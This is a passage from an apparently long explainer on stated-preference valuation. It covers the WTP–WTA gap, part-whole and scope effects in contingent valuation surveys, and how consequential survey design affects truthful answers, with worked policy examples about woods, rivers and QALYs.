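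Loss aversion may also be less common than economists had thought. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of American adults are loss-tolerant, meaning that they accept gambles that lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly with students, had found that 70–90% of participants were loss-averse. In the published version of *Looming Large*, more than half of the respondents from the general population preferred an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 to no gamble.

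Other studies have found the missing relation. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, who also co-wrote the 2023 study, reported it among Brown University students in 2019. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann found it in Germany in 2022, in a study that used a physical object. But that same year, Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler found no such relation in a representative German sample. The type of participant may explain part of the disagreement, since the American surveys contained hints of the relation among the 5–10% who did best on an intelligence test.

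Chapman and colleagues chose lottery tickets so that only money would be at stake in both tasks. This makes the test fair but limits what it can rule out. A person who takes small money losses calmly might still feel the loss of a woodland strongly, and a gamble over $10 wouldn't reveal that.

### Uncertainty about what the good is worth

Someone who doesn't know what a good is worth to her may give two different answers out of caution. Suppose a resident thinks that the wood is worth between £50 and £200 a year to her. If she is cautious, she won't pay more than £50, because it may be worth no more than that. She also won't give it up for less than £200, because it may be worth that much. The economists Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva developed this idea into a theory they call cautious utility.

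Caution can explain why experience reduces the gap and why environmental goods have some of the largest gaps. Few people have ever bought a wetland, so the range of values they might place on one is wide, whereas regular coffee drinkers know what a cup of coffee is worth to them. Caution also fits the American surveys. Under this theory, the gap and loss aversion need not go together, because people may be unsure what a ticket is worth but sure how to weigh gains against losses. However, Chapman and colleagues inferred this explanation from the pattern of answers and did not measure how unsure people were. They also find that a rival theory, in which people focus too much on the attractive features of something they received for free, could fit the same pattern under some conditions.

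If caution is the main cause, someone who would pay £50 for a good but demand £200 to give it up has truthfully reported the limits of her uncertainty about its value. A planner who uses either figure as her value mistakes a limit for an estimate. This is one reason some economists would treat the gap as a range.

### Prices and bad deals

Buyers and sellers may both be trying to avoid a bad deal. A student who gets a free water bottle may have no use for it, but she knows the shop charges £7, so she would feel foolish selling it for £1. A student without a bottle may also know the shop price, but she won't pay it for something she doesn't want.

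Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick tested this in 2012 by changing the price tag on some candy (described in Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020, *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*). With a $1.49 tag, buyers offered $1.20 on average and sellers wanted $1.58. With a $4.00 tag, buyers offered $1.54 and sellers wanted $2.88. The higher price widened the gap from 38 cents to $1.34, although the candy was the same and the sellers owned it in both cases.

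Achtypi and colleagues then asked whether owning something changes what people believe about it. They gave some participants a university water bottle, which the campus bookstore sold for £6.99, and let the others bid for one. The median seller wanted £4 and the median buyer would pay £1. Yet both groups gave very similar estimates when offered cash prizes for accurately estimating the prices of cheap, average and expensive bottles. In another experiment, ownership also had no effect on how good people thought the product was. Sellers asked for roughly what they thought a product of that quality should cost, while buyers offered much less.

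This evidence suggests that WTA for ordinary goods partly measures what people think the market would charge, so WTP may be closer to how much they want the good. The argument is harder to apply to a wood, which has no price tag. Lottery tickets don't have one either, but people may use the expected value as a guide instead, and sellers' average of 90% was much closer to it than buyers' 68%. A resident who has to name compensation for the wood might similarly look to the price of building land or the developer's profits, and her answer would then be a poor measure of how much she enjoys the wood.

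### Experimental procedure

Some of the gap may come from the way researchers ask. People selling things in everyday life start with a high price and expect to bargain, and they may do the same in an experiment. To discourage this, many experimenters draw a price at random after participants have answered. A seller who states a minimum of £4 sells at the random price if it is £4 or more, and keeps the good if it is lower. Since her answer can't change the price, overstating her minimum can only make her miss a sale she would have wanted. Economists call this procedure incentive-compatible because honest answers serve people best, though participants benefit from the rule only if they understand it.

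In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler repeated the mug experiment with careful instructions, practice rounds and an incentive-compatible procedure, and found no statistically detectable gap. They concluded that earlier gaps might reflect participants' misunderstandings rather than their preferences. But Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used similar procedures in 2011 and still found gaps for lotteries. Across the five lotteries that Chapman and colleagues reanalysed from that study, the average ratio ranged from 1.11 to 2.19, though the median was never above 1.33. In 2015 Fehr, Kübler and Rustamdjan Hakimov also found that WTP and WTA differ for some goods and groups of participants.

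Tuncel and Hammitt's results fall between these positions. They found smaller gaps in studies with incentive-compatible procedures, but concluded that hypothetical questions and weak methods could not explain the whole gap.

Surveys about public goods have more room for error than experiments in which people trade mugs, because survey respondents don't actually exchange anything. Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods*, examined 45 earlier surveys that compared WTP and WTA. In 91%, the comparison relied entirely on questions other than a single yes-or-no choice, such as asking people to name an amount, which lets them exaggerate in the hope of more compensation. In 73%, people could avoid paying even if the project went ahead. In 62%, researchers compared the two amounts only by asking the same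 people for both, so one answer could influence the other.

They designed their own survey to avoid these faults. They asked Quebec residents about protecting vast wetlands in the north of the province from mining and hydroelectric schemes. Each respondent voted yes or no on one proposal, with one group voting on a payment and a different group on compensation. The survey described the payments as compulsory if the government went ahead. Respondents then said how much they thought their answers would influence the government's decision. Among people who saw at least a moderate chance of influence, WTA was only 1.0 to 1.2 times WTP.

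By contrast, among people who thought the survey would probably change nothing, offering more compensation hardly increased the share who accepted it over a wide range of amounts, so the researchers could not estimate a sensible WTA. If many respondents in earlier surveys also thought their answers didn't matter, some of the very large ratios for environmental goods may be poor evidence of how much people value those goods.

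But the Quebec researchers could not choose who would believe in the survey. Those who did may trust the government more or object less to putting a price on nature, and such people might have a small gap however they were asked. To separate these explanations, another survey would need to change people's beliefs at random. The result is still a good reason to distrust a ratio of 6 from a survey with open questions and voluntary payments, but it doesn't show that the true ratio for wetlands is 1.

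### How weakly one person's answers agree

Economists have often assumed that a person has one value for a good, and that this value shifts down when they buy and up when they sell. If so, people who would pay more than others for a good should also demand more than others to give it up. Most experiments can't test this because they ask some people to buy and others to sell.

In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) measured the correlation between what people would pay for a lottery ticket (WTP) and what they would accept to give it up (WTA), using the first 3,000 adults in their lottery surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean that WTP and WTA rose together in a straight line, and 0 that they had no such relation. The correlation was −0.08 and −0.09 in their two independent samples, so the researchers could barely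 predict what someone would accept for a ticket from what that person would pay for it.

Careless answers can't easily explain this. Each respondent valued two tickets, and people who demanded a lot for one tended to demand a lot for the other, with a correlation of about 0.7. The correlation between what they would pay for the two tickets was about 0.75. Both kinds of answer were also fairly stable when the researchers questioned many of the same people again six months later. The respondents seem to have had settled attitudes to selling and to buying, with little connection between the two.

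In their 2023 paper, Chapman and colleagues found the same split in other questions about risk. People who demanded a lot for a ticket also tended to want a large sure payment in place of other gambles. Those who would pay a lot for a ticket needed only a modest prize to give up a sure sum for a chance of winning it. But people's answers to questions that resembled selling were a poor guide to their answers to questions that resembled buying, even though standard theory treats both as measures of the same attitude to risk.

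Loss aversion doesn't easily produce this result either. In the simple formula, WTP is *G* ÷ *λ* and WTA is *λG*. If people differ mainly in how much they value the ticket (*G*), WTP and WTA should rise together. If they differ mainly in *λ*, people who would pay less should demand more, and the correlation should be strongly negative. A correlation near zero requires the two effects to cancel almost exactly.

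The researchers found a somewhat higher correlation in other groups. It averaged about 0.2 when they reanalysed three earlier experiments covering 466 people, and was similar for the 5% of their own respondents who did best on an intelligence test. Lottery tickets may be an unusually hard case. Everybody likes money, so few people would value a ticket very highly or at nothing. The 2017 paper gives the example of someone with a food allergy, who would pay little for the food and accept little to give it up. Similarly, someone who walks in a wood every morning will probably give higher answers to both questions than someone who has never been there.

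Even so, the finding weakens the idea that WTP and WTA are distorted measures of a single value. It also makes it difficult to estimate WTA from WTP. Multiplying each person's WTP by the usual ratio could give the right total but misidentify who would lose most, which matters if the government intends to compensate those people.

### Choosing a measure

Suppose a council wants to build a road through a wood that 10,000 households use. After construction costs, the road is worth £2 million to drivers. The households would pay £100 each on average to keep the wood, but would want £328 each to give it up. This ratio of 3.28 is the average from Tuncel and Hammitt's study.

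| | Wood valued at WTP | Wood valued at WTA |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to drivers, after costs | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Loss to households | £1,000,000 | £3,280,000 |
| Net benefit | £1,000,000 | −£1,280,000 |

The road passes if the council uses WTP and fails if it uses WTA, even though the road, the wood and the households are the same in both columns.

Jack Knetsch, who helped run the mug experiments, argued that planners should use WTA when people face a loss. Asking households what they would pay to keep the wood treats them as if they had to buy something they already enjoy. Since people usually name smaller amounts when they pay, a government that values losses this way will approve too many harmful projects and set damages for pollution too low. Knetsch also argued that gains and losses should be measured from the state people regard as normal, even if conditions were different just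 before the policy. Cleaning up an oil spill improves a dirty beach, but residents may see it as restoring what they lost, in which case WTA is also the right measure of its benefit.

James Hammitt, a Harvard economist and co-author of the meta-analysis, has approached the choice through the compensation tests that economists use to justify cost-benefit analysis. Under the test proposed by the economist Nicholas Kaldor, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, so the winners' WTP is compared with the losers' WTA. The road fails because the drivers could offer at most £2 million and the households want £3.28 million. Under the test proposed by John Hicks, another economist, a project passes if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up. The road passes this test because the households could offer at most £1 million and the drivers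 would want at least £2 million.

When the gap is small, the tests rarely disagree. When it is large, they can favour whichever arrangement the government starts from. If the wood is already there, the households would need more to give it up than the drivers could pay. But if the government starts from the road, and replacing it with an identical wood would cost the drivers £2 million, the households could not pay enough to get the wood. Before either calculation can settle the matter, someone has to decide whether the households have a right to the wood, which cannot be determined by a survey of values.

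The cause of the gap also matters. If the wood is irreplaceable, the £328 measures a real loss, and using £100 would understate it. If the households are bargaining or guessing at a fair price, £328 overstates the loss even if they have a right to the wood. Loss aversion is harder to judge. Knetsch took it as a fact about how much losses matter to people, while others regard it as an error and would use a formula to remove it from the answers. A person who would soon get used to a path through different woods may overestimate the loss when she imagines it, much as healthy people overestimate how miserable many illnesses would make them.

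Health services face the same question when they withdraw a treatment. Rotteveel and colleagues suggest that a service might accept a higher cost per QALY for a treatment it already funds than for a new one. With a ratio of 1.86, a service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY for new drugs would keep an existing drug that cost up to £55,800 per QALY. Current patients might see that as fair, but the same budget funds new treatments, so other patients would lose health because their drug arrived later. Those patients can't report the loss because they don't know what they are missing.

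Official guidance mostly favours WTP. The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, sets out its rules for analysis in Circular A-4. It replaced the 2003 version in 2023 but restored it in February 2025. The office says in that version that economists generally find WTP the most appropriate measure and easier to estimate, but that WTA can also be valid. It acknowledges that experiments have found large gaps between the two even when income effects are small. The UK government's Green Book allows for surveys of what people would pay or accept, but the British figure for preventing a road death is a WTP value.

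The US expert panel that endorsed referendum questions in 1993 also recommended WTP, because it gives conservative estimates. That made sense for a court deciding how much an oil company should pay, where a low estimate guards against excessive damages, but less so for a proposed road through a wood, where a low value makes it easier to justify cutting the wood down. Vossler and colleagues argue that when people have a right to a good, relying on WTP leads governments to provide too little of it. They cite Patrick Lloyd-Smith and Wiktor Adamowicz, who found fourteen times as many WTP studies as WTA studies in a large database of environmental values.

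A planner should therefore use WTA when a project would take away something people have a recognised right to, provided that the survey gives them good reason to answer honestly. An open question about compensation doesn't give them that reason. If only WTP figures exist, the analyst can still work out how large the ratio of WTA to WTP would have to be to reverse the decision. For the road through the wood it is 2, well below the average of 6.23 for environmental goods but above the 1.0 to 1.2 that Vossler and colleagues found in Quebec.

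## Why do the values of the parts not add up to the value of the whole?

A planner who has settled on willingness to pay (WTP) still has to decide how much of a good each question should cover. A council that plans to clean up four rivers can ask residents what they would pay for all four, or ask about each river separately and add up the answers. Asking separately tends to produce a larger total. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a second clean river may matter less than the first, but experiments have found larger differences than coherent preferences allow.

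### Three patterns under one name

Researchers have used the word "embedding" for several patterns in survey answers. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* avoids the word because some of these patterns contradict economic theory and others don't. Three of them matter here:

- Part-whole effect: separate valuations of a good's parts add up to more than the valuation of the whole. Residents offer £20 for each of four rivers but £40 for all four.
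- Scope insensitivity: the stated value changes little or not at all when the amount of the good changes a lot. One group offers £20 for one river, and another group offers £21 for four.
- Order effect: the value of a good depends on when the question about it comes. Residents offer £20 for a river if the survey starts with it, but £8 if they have just valued all four.

Someone who would give £20 to any environmental cause, whatever its size, shows both scope insensitivity and a part-whole effect. A resident who offers £20 for each of four rivers and £60 for all four together responds strongly to the number of rivers, but she still shows a part-whole effect because her separate offers total £80.

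Whether an order effect is a contradiction depends on how the questions are linked. In some surveys, each good is offered in addition to the earlier ones, so a resident who already has three clean rivers, and has paid for them, can reasonably value a fourth less. In other surveys, each good is offered instead of the others, so she values each from the same starting point and the order should make no difference.

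### The adding-up condition

Coherent preferences do imply an exact relation between the parts and the whole. Let *a* be the most a person would pay for good A alone, *b* the most she would then pay to add good B, and *t* the most she would pay for both at once. If *u* is her utility and *M* her income, these definitions give

*u*(*M* − *a*, A) = *u*(*M*, neither)

*u*(*M* − *a* − *b*, A and B) = *u*(*M* − *a*, A)

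*u*(*M* − *t*, A and B) = *u*(*M*, neither)

Buying A for *a* and then B for *b* leaves her exactly as well off as having neither. Buying both for *t* does the same, so *t* = *a* + *b*, or

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once she has A)

The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues illustrated this condition in 1993 with a coffee and a doughnut (recounted in Poe, 2016, *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices*). One group says what it would pay for a coffee. A second group, already given a coffee, says what it would pay for a doughnut. A third group says what it would pay for both, and its answer should equal the sum of the other two.

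Suppose people would pay £2 for a coffee, £2 for a doughnut on its own, and £1.20 for a doughnut once they have a coffee. They should then be willing to pay £3.20 for both. An analyst who adds the two stand-alone values gets £4, which is 80p too high even though people's answers are consistent. If people offer only £2.50 for the pair, their answers are inconsistent by 70p.

Strictly, the people who value the doughnut should also have paid for their coffee, because paying leaves them with less to spend. This hardly matters for a £2 coffee. The condition holds whether the goods replace each other or go well together, and however quickly people tire of them.

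### Rescue equipment, birds and restaurant meals

*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) started much of the dispute with a survey about public services that fit inside one another. One group said what they would pay for a broad set of environmental services, then how much of that sum they would assign to disaster preparedness, and then how much of the disaster preparedness amount they would assign to rescue equipment and personnel. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the equipment and personnel. According to Poe, the typical value of the equipment and personnel varied by a factor of 8 to 16, and it was lowest when people reached it last. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that such surveys produce arbitrary values.

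Some of this fall is consistent with theory. People who start with the broad question think about many services that compete for their money, and dividing up a sum is a different task from offering one. An eightfold fall is hard to explain this way, but we can't tell from this design how much of it is legitimate. That would have required asking another group to value the remaining services on the assumption that the rescue equipment was already there.

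Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) report a simpler test in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They asked 1,205 shoppers in two malls in Georgia about migratory birds that die in ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds with wire nets would save the birds but raise the price of oil products. The questionnaire asked for the most the respondent's household would agree to pay each year. Each person saw one of three versions, which differed only in one number.

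| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's 8.5 million birds, as described | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences in average payment between the versions was statistically significant. The answers varied so widely that the true average for the largest version could plausibly be anywhere from about $21 less to $37 more than for the smallest. Even $37 more would be an increase of less than half for a hundred times as many birds. A household's average payment per bird fell from 4 cents in the smallest version to less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest.

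Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it expected damage claims based on this kind of survey. The researchers say the company did not influence the design or the choice of topics. The survey itself raises more serious doubts. Shoppers filled it in without an interviewer, taking 10 to 12 minutes on average. The researchers set aside 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or said zero in protest, though keeping the extreme answers did not change the conclusion. The percentages also made all three numbers look small. It would be reasonable to see little difference between them if you care mainly about whether the bird population survives, but not if you care about each bird.

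Neither study involved real payments, and few people have ever bought rescue equipment or bird nets. *Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?* (Bateman, Munro and colleagues, 1997) avoided both problems by selling vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal. One part was a pizza and the other was coffee and dessert. Participants could end up buying the vouchers, under an incentive-compatible procedure. The values of the parts consistently added up to more than the value of the whole, and the answers failed three of the four adding-up tests. Although this is only one experiment, it is the most telling of the three studies, because people know how much they like pizza and have no reason to make a moral statement about it.

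Order effects also appear with ordinary goods. In 2004 Ian Bateman and colleagues asked 70 students at the University of East Anglia how much they would pay for small, medium and large improvements to a lake on the campus. The improvements were alternatives to one another, so the order should not have mattered, but students offered more for the small improvement when it came first than when it followed the larger ones. Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen tested for the same effect in 2008 with real purchases. Their participants offered an average of 2.40 Canadian dollars for a pack of orange juice when they valued it first, and 1.67 when they valued it after bundles that also contained pens, correction tape and a camera. The effect of order was less clear for the largest bundle.

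### Explanations that keep preferences coherent

People may want each extra unit less than the one before. A family that can swim in one clean river gains less from a second, and 200,000 birds may not be worth a hundred times as much as 2,000. Diminishing value explains why WTP rises more slowly than the amount of a good. But it can't explain failures of the adding-up test, because people in that test value the second part when they already have the first, so their answers should include the fall in value.

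Substitution works in a similar way between different goods. Suppose a resident would pay £20 for either a clean river or a clean lake, but wants only one place to swim. If the two are perfect substitutes for her, she would pay £20 for both together and nothing for the second once she has the first. Her answers about each separately would add up to £40, while her answer about both together would be £20, even though her preferences are coherent. Substitution can account for a part-whole effect in stand-alone values, and for falling values in a list where each good is added to the ones before it. It can't explain why orange juice loses value when people have merely considered buying it in a bundle.

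A limited income is a weak explanation for small purchases, since most people who can afford a pizza can also afford a dessert. But people may keep a smaller budget in mind, such as £50 a year for good causes. A woman with this budget might offer £50 for one river and £50 for four. If she had to pay £50 for the first river, she would have nothing left for the other three, and her answers would add up. If she is told that somebody else will clean the first river at no cost to her, she still has her £50 and can offer it for the other three. Her answers then fail the test because she keeps money for good causes separate from the rest of her income. A budget for good causes would not explain the restaurant voucher results, though.

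### Payment as support for a cause

Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, argue that many respondents are expressing support for a cause rather than buying a good. In the purchase model, a person compares having the good and less money with keeping things as they are. In the contribution model, she names a sum that expresses how strongly she supports a good cause. They give the example of someone who would pay the same to end famine in Ethiopia as in the whole of Africa. Under the purchase model, this implies that she puts no value on ending famine in the rest of Africa once Ethiopia is safe. Under the contribution model, it means only that she feels equally strongly about both causes when she considers them separately.

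To test the idea, researchers recruited 1,441 visitors at a science museum in San Francisco and showed them brief headlines about 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened reptiles on the Mexican coast. Different people said how much money they would give voluntarily, how far they would support government action, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing. The problems ranked in a very similar order on all four measures. This suggests that the sums people offered reflected which causes they cared about most, but it doesn't show that the sums measured what a particular amount of progress was worth.

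The museum study asked for voluntary gifts, which makes the contribution model more likely to fit. People may think differently about compulsory payments. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, another test of the contribution model, found that a psychological theory of altruism explained stated payments for environmental quality except when the survey described them as taxes. Results from donation questions are therefore a poor guide to what people would say about a tax.

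*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on this insensitivity, including cases where the values of the parts did not add up to the value of the whole. Baron and Greene favoured an explanation based on prominence, in which people concentrate on the kind of good and neglect how much of it there is. For example, people asked about birds picture an exhausted bird covered in oil, and the picture is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The results generally did not fit explanations based on the contribution model, the pleasure of giving or fixed budgets for certain goods.

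Attention could also explain the restaurant vouchers. People think more about a dessert when they value it alone than when it comes with a pizza. A survey that lists the parts separately would then get higher values simply because it mentions each one. Unlike the contribution model, this account works for private goods as well as public ones. It also makes the planner's problem worse, because there may be no right amount of attention to give to each part.

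### How much sensitivity is enough?

In 1993, an expert panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to treat a survey as unreliable if its answers did not respond adequately to the scope of the damage. Diamond, Desvousges, Kahneman and the economist Jerry Hausman were among those who had testified to the panel for oil and chemical companies. On the other side, Richard Carson, later the best-known defender of these surveys, had led Alaska's study of the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

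The panel's word "inadequately" was open to interpretation. A scope test checks whether people pay significantly more for a larger amount, but with enough respondents even a 50-cent difference becomes statistically significant. Arrow, Solow and other panel members explained in 1994 that they had meant a plausible response rather than a merely detectable one.

Economists have since tried to measure the response with a scope elasticity, the percentage by which WTP rises when the amount of the good rises by 1%. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values of the amounts *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the elasticity is

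*e* = ln(*V*₂ ÷ *V*₁) ÷ ln(*Q*₂ ÷ *Q*₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the good doubles its value, and an elasticity of 0 means that the amount makes no difference to its value. The average answers for 2,000 and 200,000 birds imply an elasticity of 0.02. The elasticity was higher, at 0.34, for the car-safety question in the British survey of the 1980s, but in theory it should be very close to 1 for such small changes in risk.

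For environmental goods, no such benchmark exists. In 2021 Anders Dugstad and colleagues estimated elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58 from a Norwegian choice experiment on renewable energy, and judged them plausible. They may be right, since people may care less about each further wind farm than about the first. But a low elasticity could also mean that people ignored the quantities. If WTP has a constant elasticity *e*, the stand-alone values of *n* equal parts add up to *n*^(1 − *e*) times the value of the whole. With an elasticity of 0.5, the values of four parts add up to twice the value of the whole. To find out whether people are contradicting themselves, a researcher has to ask what each further part is worth to someone who already has the earlier ones.

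The valuation of the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows the difficulty. Richard Bishop, Kevin Boyle, Carson and colleagues reported in 2017 what American households would pay in a one-off tax to prevent a similar disaster. One version of the survey described damage to marshes and birds and the loss of recreation. A longer version added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Households would pay an average of $136 in the shorter version and $153 in the longer one. The $153 average implied a national total of $17.2 billion.

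The survey therefore passed a scope test. It is harder to say whether $17 is a sensible price for the extra damage. A longer list of effects should add little if most households mainly wanted to prevent another huge spill, but $17 looks low beside $136 if they cared about the dolphins and turtles themselves. In an adding-up test, researchers would ask a separate group what they would pay to protect the animals on the longer list if a programme already prevented the other damage. An average near $17 would support the survey's figures, while an average of $100 would mean that the total depended on how the researchers had divided up the damage.

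In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), Hausman called the method hopeless after two decades of research and argued that its results don't reflect stable preferences until surveys can reliably pass this stricter adding-up test. Carson (2012), in an article also called *Contingent Valuation*, disagreed, arguing that a well-designed survey can reliably show what the public would give up for a clearly described public good. In *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), Haab, Interis and colleagues replied to Hausman that surveys tend to pass scope tests, and disputed that the adding-up test should decide the matter.

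Few surveys have tried the adding-up test, partly because it requires several large groups and a believable story about why people already have some of the good. Diamond and his colleagues found that answers passed the test with two parts but failed with three. In 2015 William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train divided improvements to river and lake quality into four parts, and the answers failed again. The economist John Whitehead has disputed their result, questioning the quality of the data and how they carried out the survey. Passing with two parts is weak evidence of consistency, because noisy answers can hide a moderate discrepancy, and a tendency to overvalue each part creates a larger discrepancy as the number of parts grows.

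Poe rejects the assumption behind Hausman's demand because he thinks economists should judge surveys by whether people behave the same way when they really pay, not by a theory that real behaviour also violates. The restaurant vouchers support him because actual purchases failed the test too, so a survey can hardly be faulted for failing it. His argument defends surveys as a guide to behaviour, but it doesn't help a planner choose between one value for the whole programme and a larger total for its parts, because both may accurately report what people would do.

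The problem affects valuations of health as well as wildlife. Sund and Svensson (2017), in *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, surveyed 1,400 people in Sweden and found that they would not pay more for larger expected improvements in quality of life. In the Netherlands, *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective* also found no significant relation between what people would pay and the size of the QALY gain, although the kind of benefit did affect their answers. The value of a QALY, like the value of preventing a road death, then depends on the size of the gain in the question. If a health service based its spending limit on such a survey, the treatments it funded would depend on the size of the gain the survey described.

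### Splitting a programme

Suppose a council with 100,000 households has £3 million to spend. It can clean up four rivers for £750,000 each or create a country park for £3 million. In a survey, households offer an average of £55 for the park and £40 for the four rivers together. A consultant working for the rivers department asks about each river separately and gets £20 for each.

| Programme and question | Value per household | Total value | Value minus cost |
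|---|---|---|---|
| Park, one question | £55 | £5.5 million | £2.5 million |
| Four rivers, one question | £40 | £4 million | £1 million |
| Four rivers, separate questions added up | £80 | £8 million | £5 million |

The council builds the park if it asks about the rivers together and cleans the rivers if it asks about them separately. Asking about each river on the assumption that the earlier ones are already clean removes the consultant's error. If the households are coherent, they might then offer £20, £9, £6 and £5, which add up to £40, and the council builds the park. But if they fail the adding-up test, they might offer £20, £17, £15 and £13, which add up to £65. The rivers are then valued at £6.5 million, £3.5 million more than they cost, and the council cleans them even though the consultant asked the right question.

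Asking about each river separately can mislead the council even when everyone's preferences are coherent. Cleaning each river costs £7.50 per household, so all four seem worth cleaning when each is valued on its own at £20. In the coherent answers, however, the third river adds only £6 and the fourth £5, so only the first two are worth cleaning. The economists John Hoehn and Alan Randall warned in 1989 that too many proposals pass a cost-benefit test when governments assess each one as if it were the only one.

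The council should ask about the same level at which it will make its decision. If it must clean all four rivers or none, it should ask about all four. If it can stop after two, it needs to know what the third is worth once the first two are clean. It should not always ask about the whole, because the four rivers are part of its environmental spending, which is part of its total budget, and a question about everything the council does would be too vague to answer.

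The council also has to describe the competing programmes in equal detail. Otherwise the parks department could hire its own consultant to ask separately about the lake, the playground and the woodland paths, and the park might win again. The council should fix the list of projects before anyone writes a questionnaire, so that no department can raise the value of its programme by splitting it up.

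## Can better surveys remove the contradictions?

Economists who defend stated-preference surveys often blame the contradictions on bad questionnaires. Respondents may see no reason to answer carefully, or may be putting a price on something for the first time. If so, a council that gets inconsistent values for its rivers needs a better survey rather than a new theory of preferences. Researchers can test this by improving one feature of a survey and checking whether the contradictions remain. Requiring real payment does not remove them by itself, since people who bought restaurant vouchers also contradicted themselves, but other improvements may help more.

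### Reasons to answer truthfully

Richard Carson and the economist Theodore Groves call a survey question consequential if respondents care about the outcome of a decision and think their answers might influence it. If nothing depends on the answer, every answer serves a respondent equally well, so economic theory makes no prediction about what she will say.

A consequential question can still reward untruthful answers. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw from Carson and Groves's work four conditions that together make a truthful answer the best one:

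- The respondent cares about the outcome.
- The government can make people pay if the project goes ahead.
- The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project.
- An extra yes vote never makes the project less likely, and sometimes makes it more likely.

The proof is short. Suppose a resident votes on cleaning a river for £20 in tax. Let *U*₁ be her utility with the clean river and the tax, and *U*₀ her utility with neither. If the project's chance of going ahead is *p*(yes) when she votes yes and *p*(no) when she votes no, then voting yes rather than no changes her expected utility by

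[*p*(yes) − *p*(no)] × (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

The first bracket can't be negative, so she should vote yes if she prefers the river to the £20, and no if she prefers the money. This holds however other people vote, and whether her influence is one in a hundred or one in a million.

In a paper printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Carson, Groves and Mark Machina examined what happens when the conditions fail. Suppose a charity asks people whether they would give £20 to clean the river. A resident who wants a clean river should say yes even if she would never give £20, because her answer encourages the charity to start collecting and she can leave the paying to others. People have the same reason to say yes when a company asks whether they would buy a new product, since a yes may bring the product into the shops without committing them to buy it.

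| What the survey asks about | Is a truthful answer best for someone who wants the good? |
|---|---|
| New public good, compulsory payment | Yes |
| New public good, voluntary payment | No, because saying yes costs nothing |
| New private good | No, for the same reason |
| Which of two new public goods to provide | Yes |
| A change in an existing private good | Yes, but it doesn't show how much people would buy |

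This reasoning makes some anomalies look sensible. If a resident should say yes to the charity whenever she wants any improvement, her answer needn't depend on whether the charity plans to clean one river or four. Someone who doubts that the council can clean even one river also has no reason to offer more for four.

Open questions also let people answer tactically. A resident who would pay £20 but expects a tax of £10 might name £500 to raise the average. Her neighbour, who would also pay £20 but expects a tax of £30, might say zero to lower it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that no question with more than two possible answers can rule out such tactics without assumptions about people's preferences.

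When a survey asks a series of yes-or-no questions, a resident who values the river at £30 may reject it at £20 if she expects a later question to offer it at £10. Vossler and colleagues show that answering truthfully is still a respondent's best strategy if, among other things, only one project can go ahead and each vote affects only the project it is about. In most surveys, respondents have to guess how officials will use their answers, and many may guess that these conditions don't hold.

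The proof also assumes that the resident already knows whether she prefers the river to the £20. Good incentives give her a reason to report her preferences but can't make them coherent.

### Survey answers and real payments

Vossler and his co-authors tested the theory with 220 volunteers in Quebec City, who each voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland. Supporting a proposal could cost a participant between C$10 and C$75. In three of the four groups, participants received C$100 in cash and knew that one proposal might go ahead, in which case they would all have to pay. The researchers told two of these groups, but not the third, how the proposal would be chosen. The fourth group took an ordinary survey, in which votes had no direct financial consequences but participants knew that a government agency would see the results.

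The three paying groups gave statistically similar values. For a roadside planting of three rows, 600 metres long, the survey group would pay C$59.63 on average, 32% more than the C$45.05 in one of the paying groups. When the researchers left out survey respondents who expected their choices to have a weak influence on the authorities at best, the remaining difference from the paying groups was no longer statistically significant.

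This suggests that people answer more truthfully when they think officials will listen. But the comparison included only 30 of the 55 respondents, so it could easily have missed a real difference. People who trust the authorities may also differ in other ways from those who don't, which was a problem in the later Quebec survey on wetlands too.

Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews of contingent valuation that put it at a factor of between 1.2 and 3.13. The paper itself reviews 57 studies of choice experiments. Health studies often found a negligible bias and environmental studies gave mixed results, while substantial bias was common in studies of transport and consumer goods. Many studies found that people overstated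 how likely they were to buy something at all, but not how much more they would pay for a better version. A survey may therefore correctly measure the value a third row of trees adds, yet exaggerate what people would pay to have any trees at all. In the Quebec survey, however, respondents also overstated the value of extra rows and extra length.

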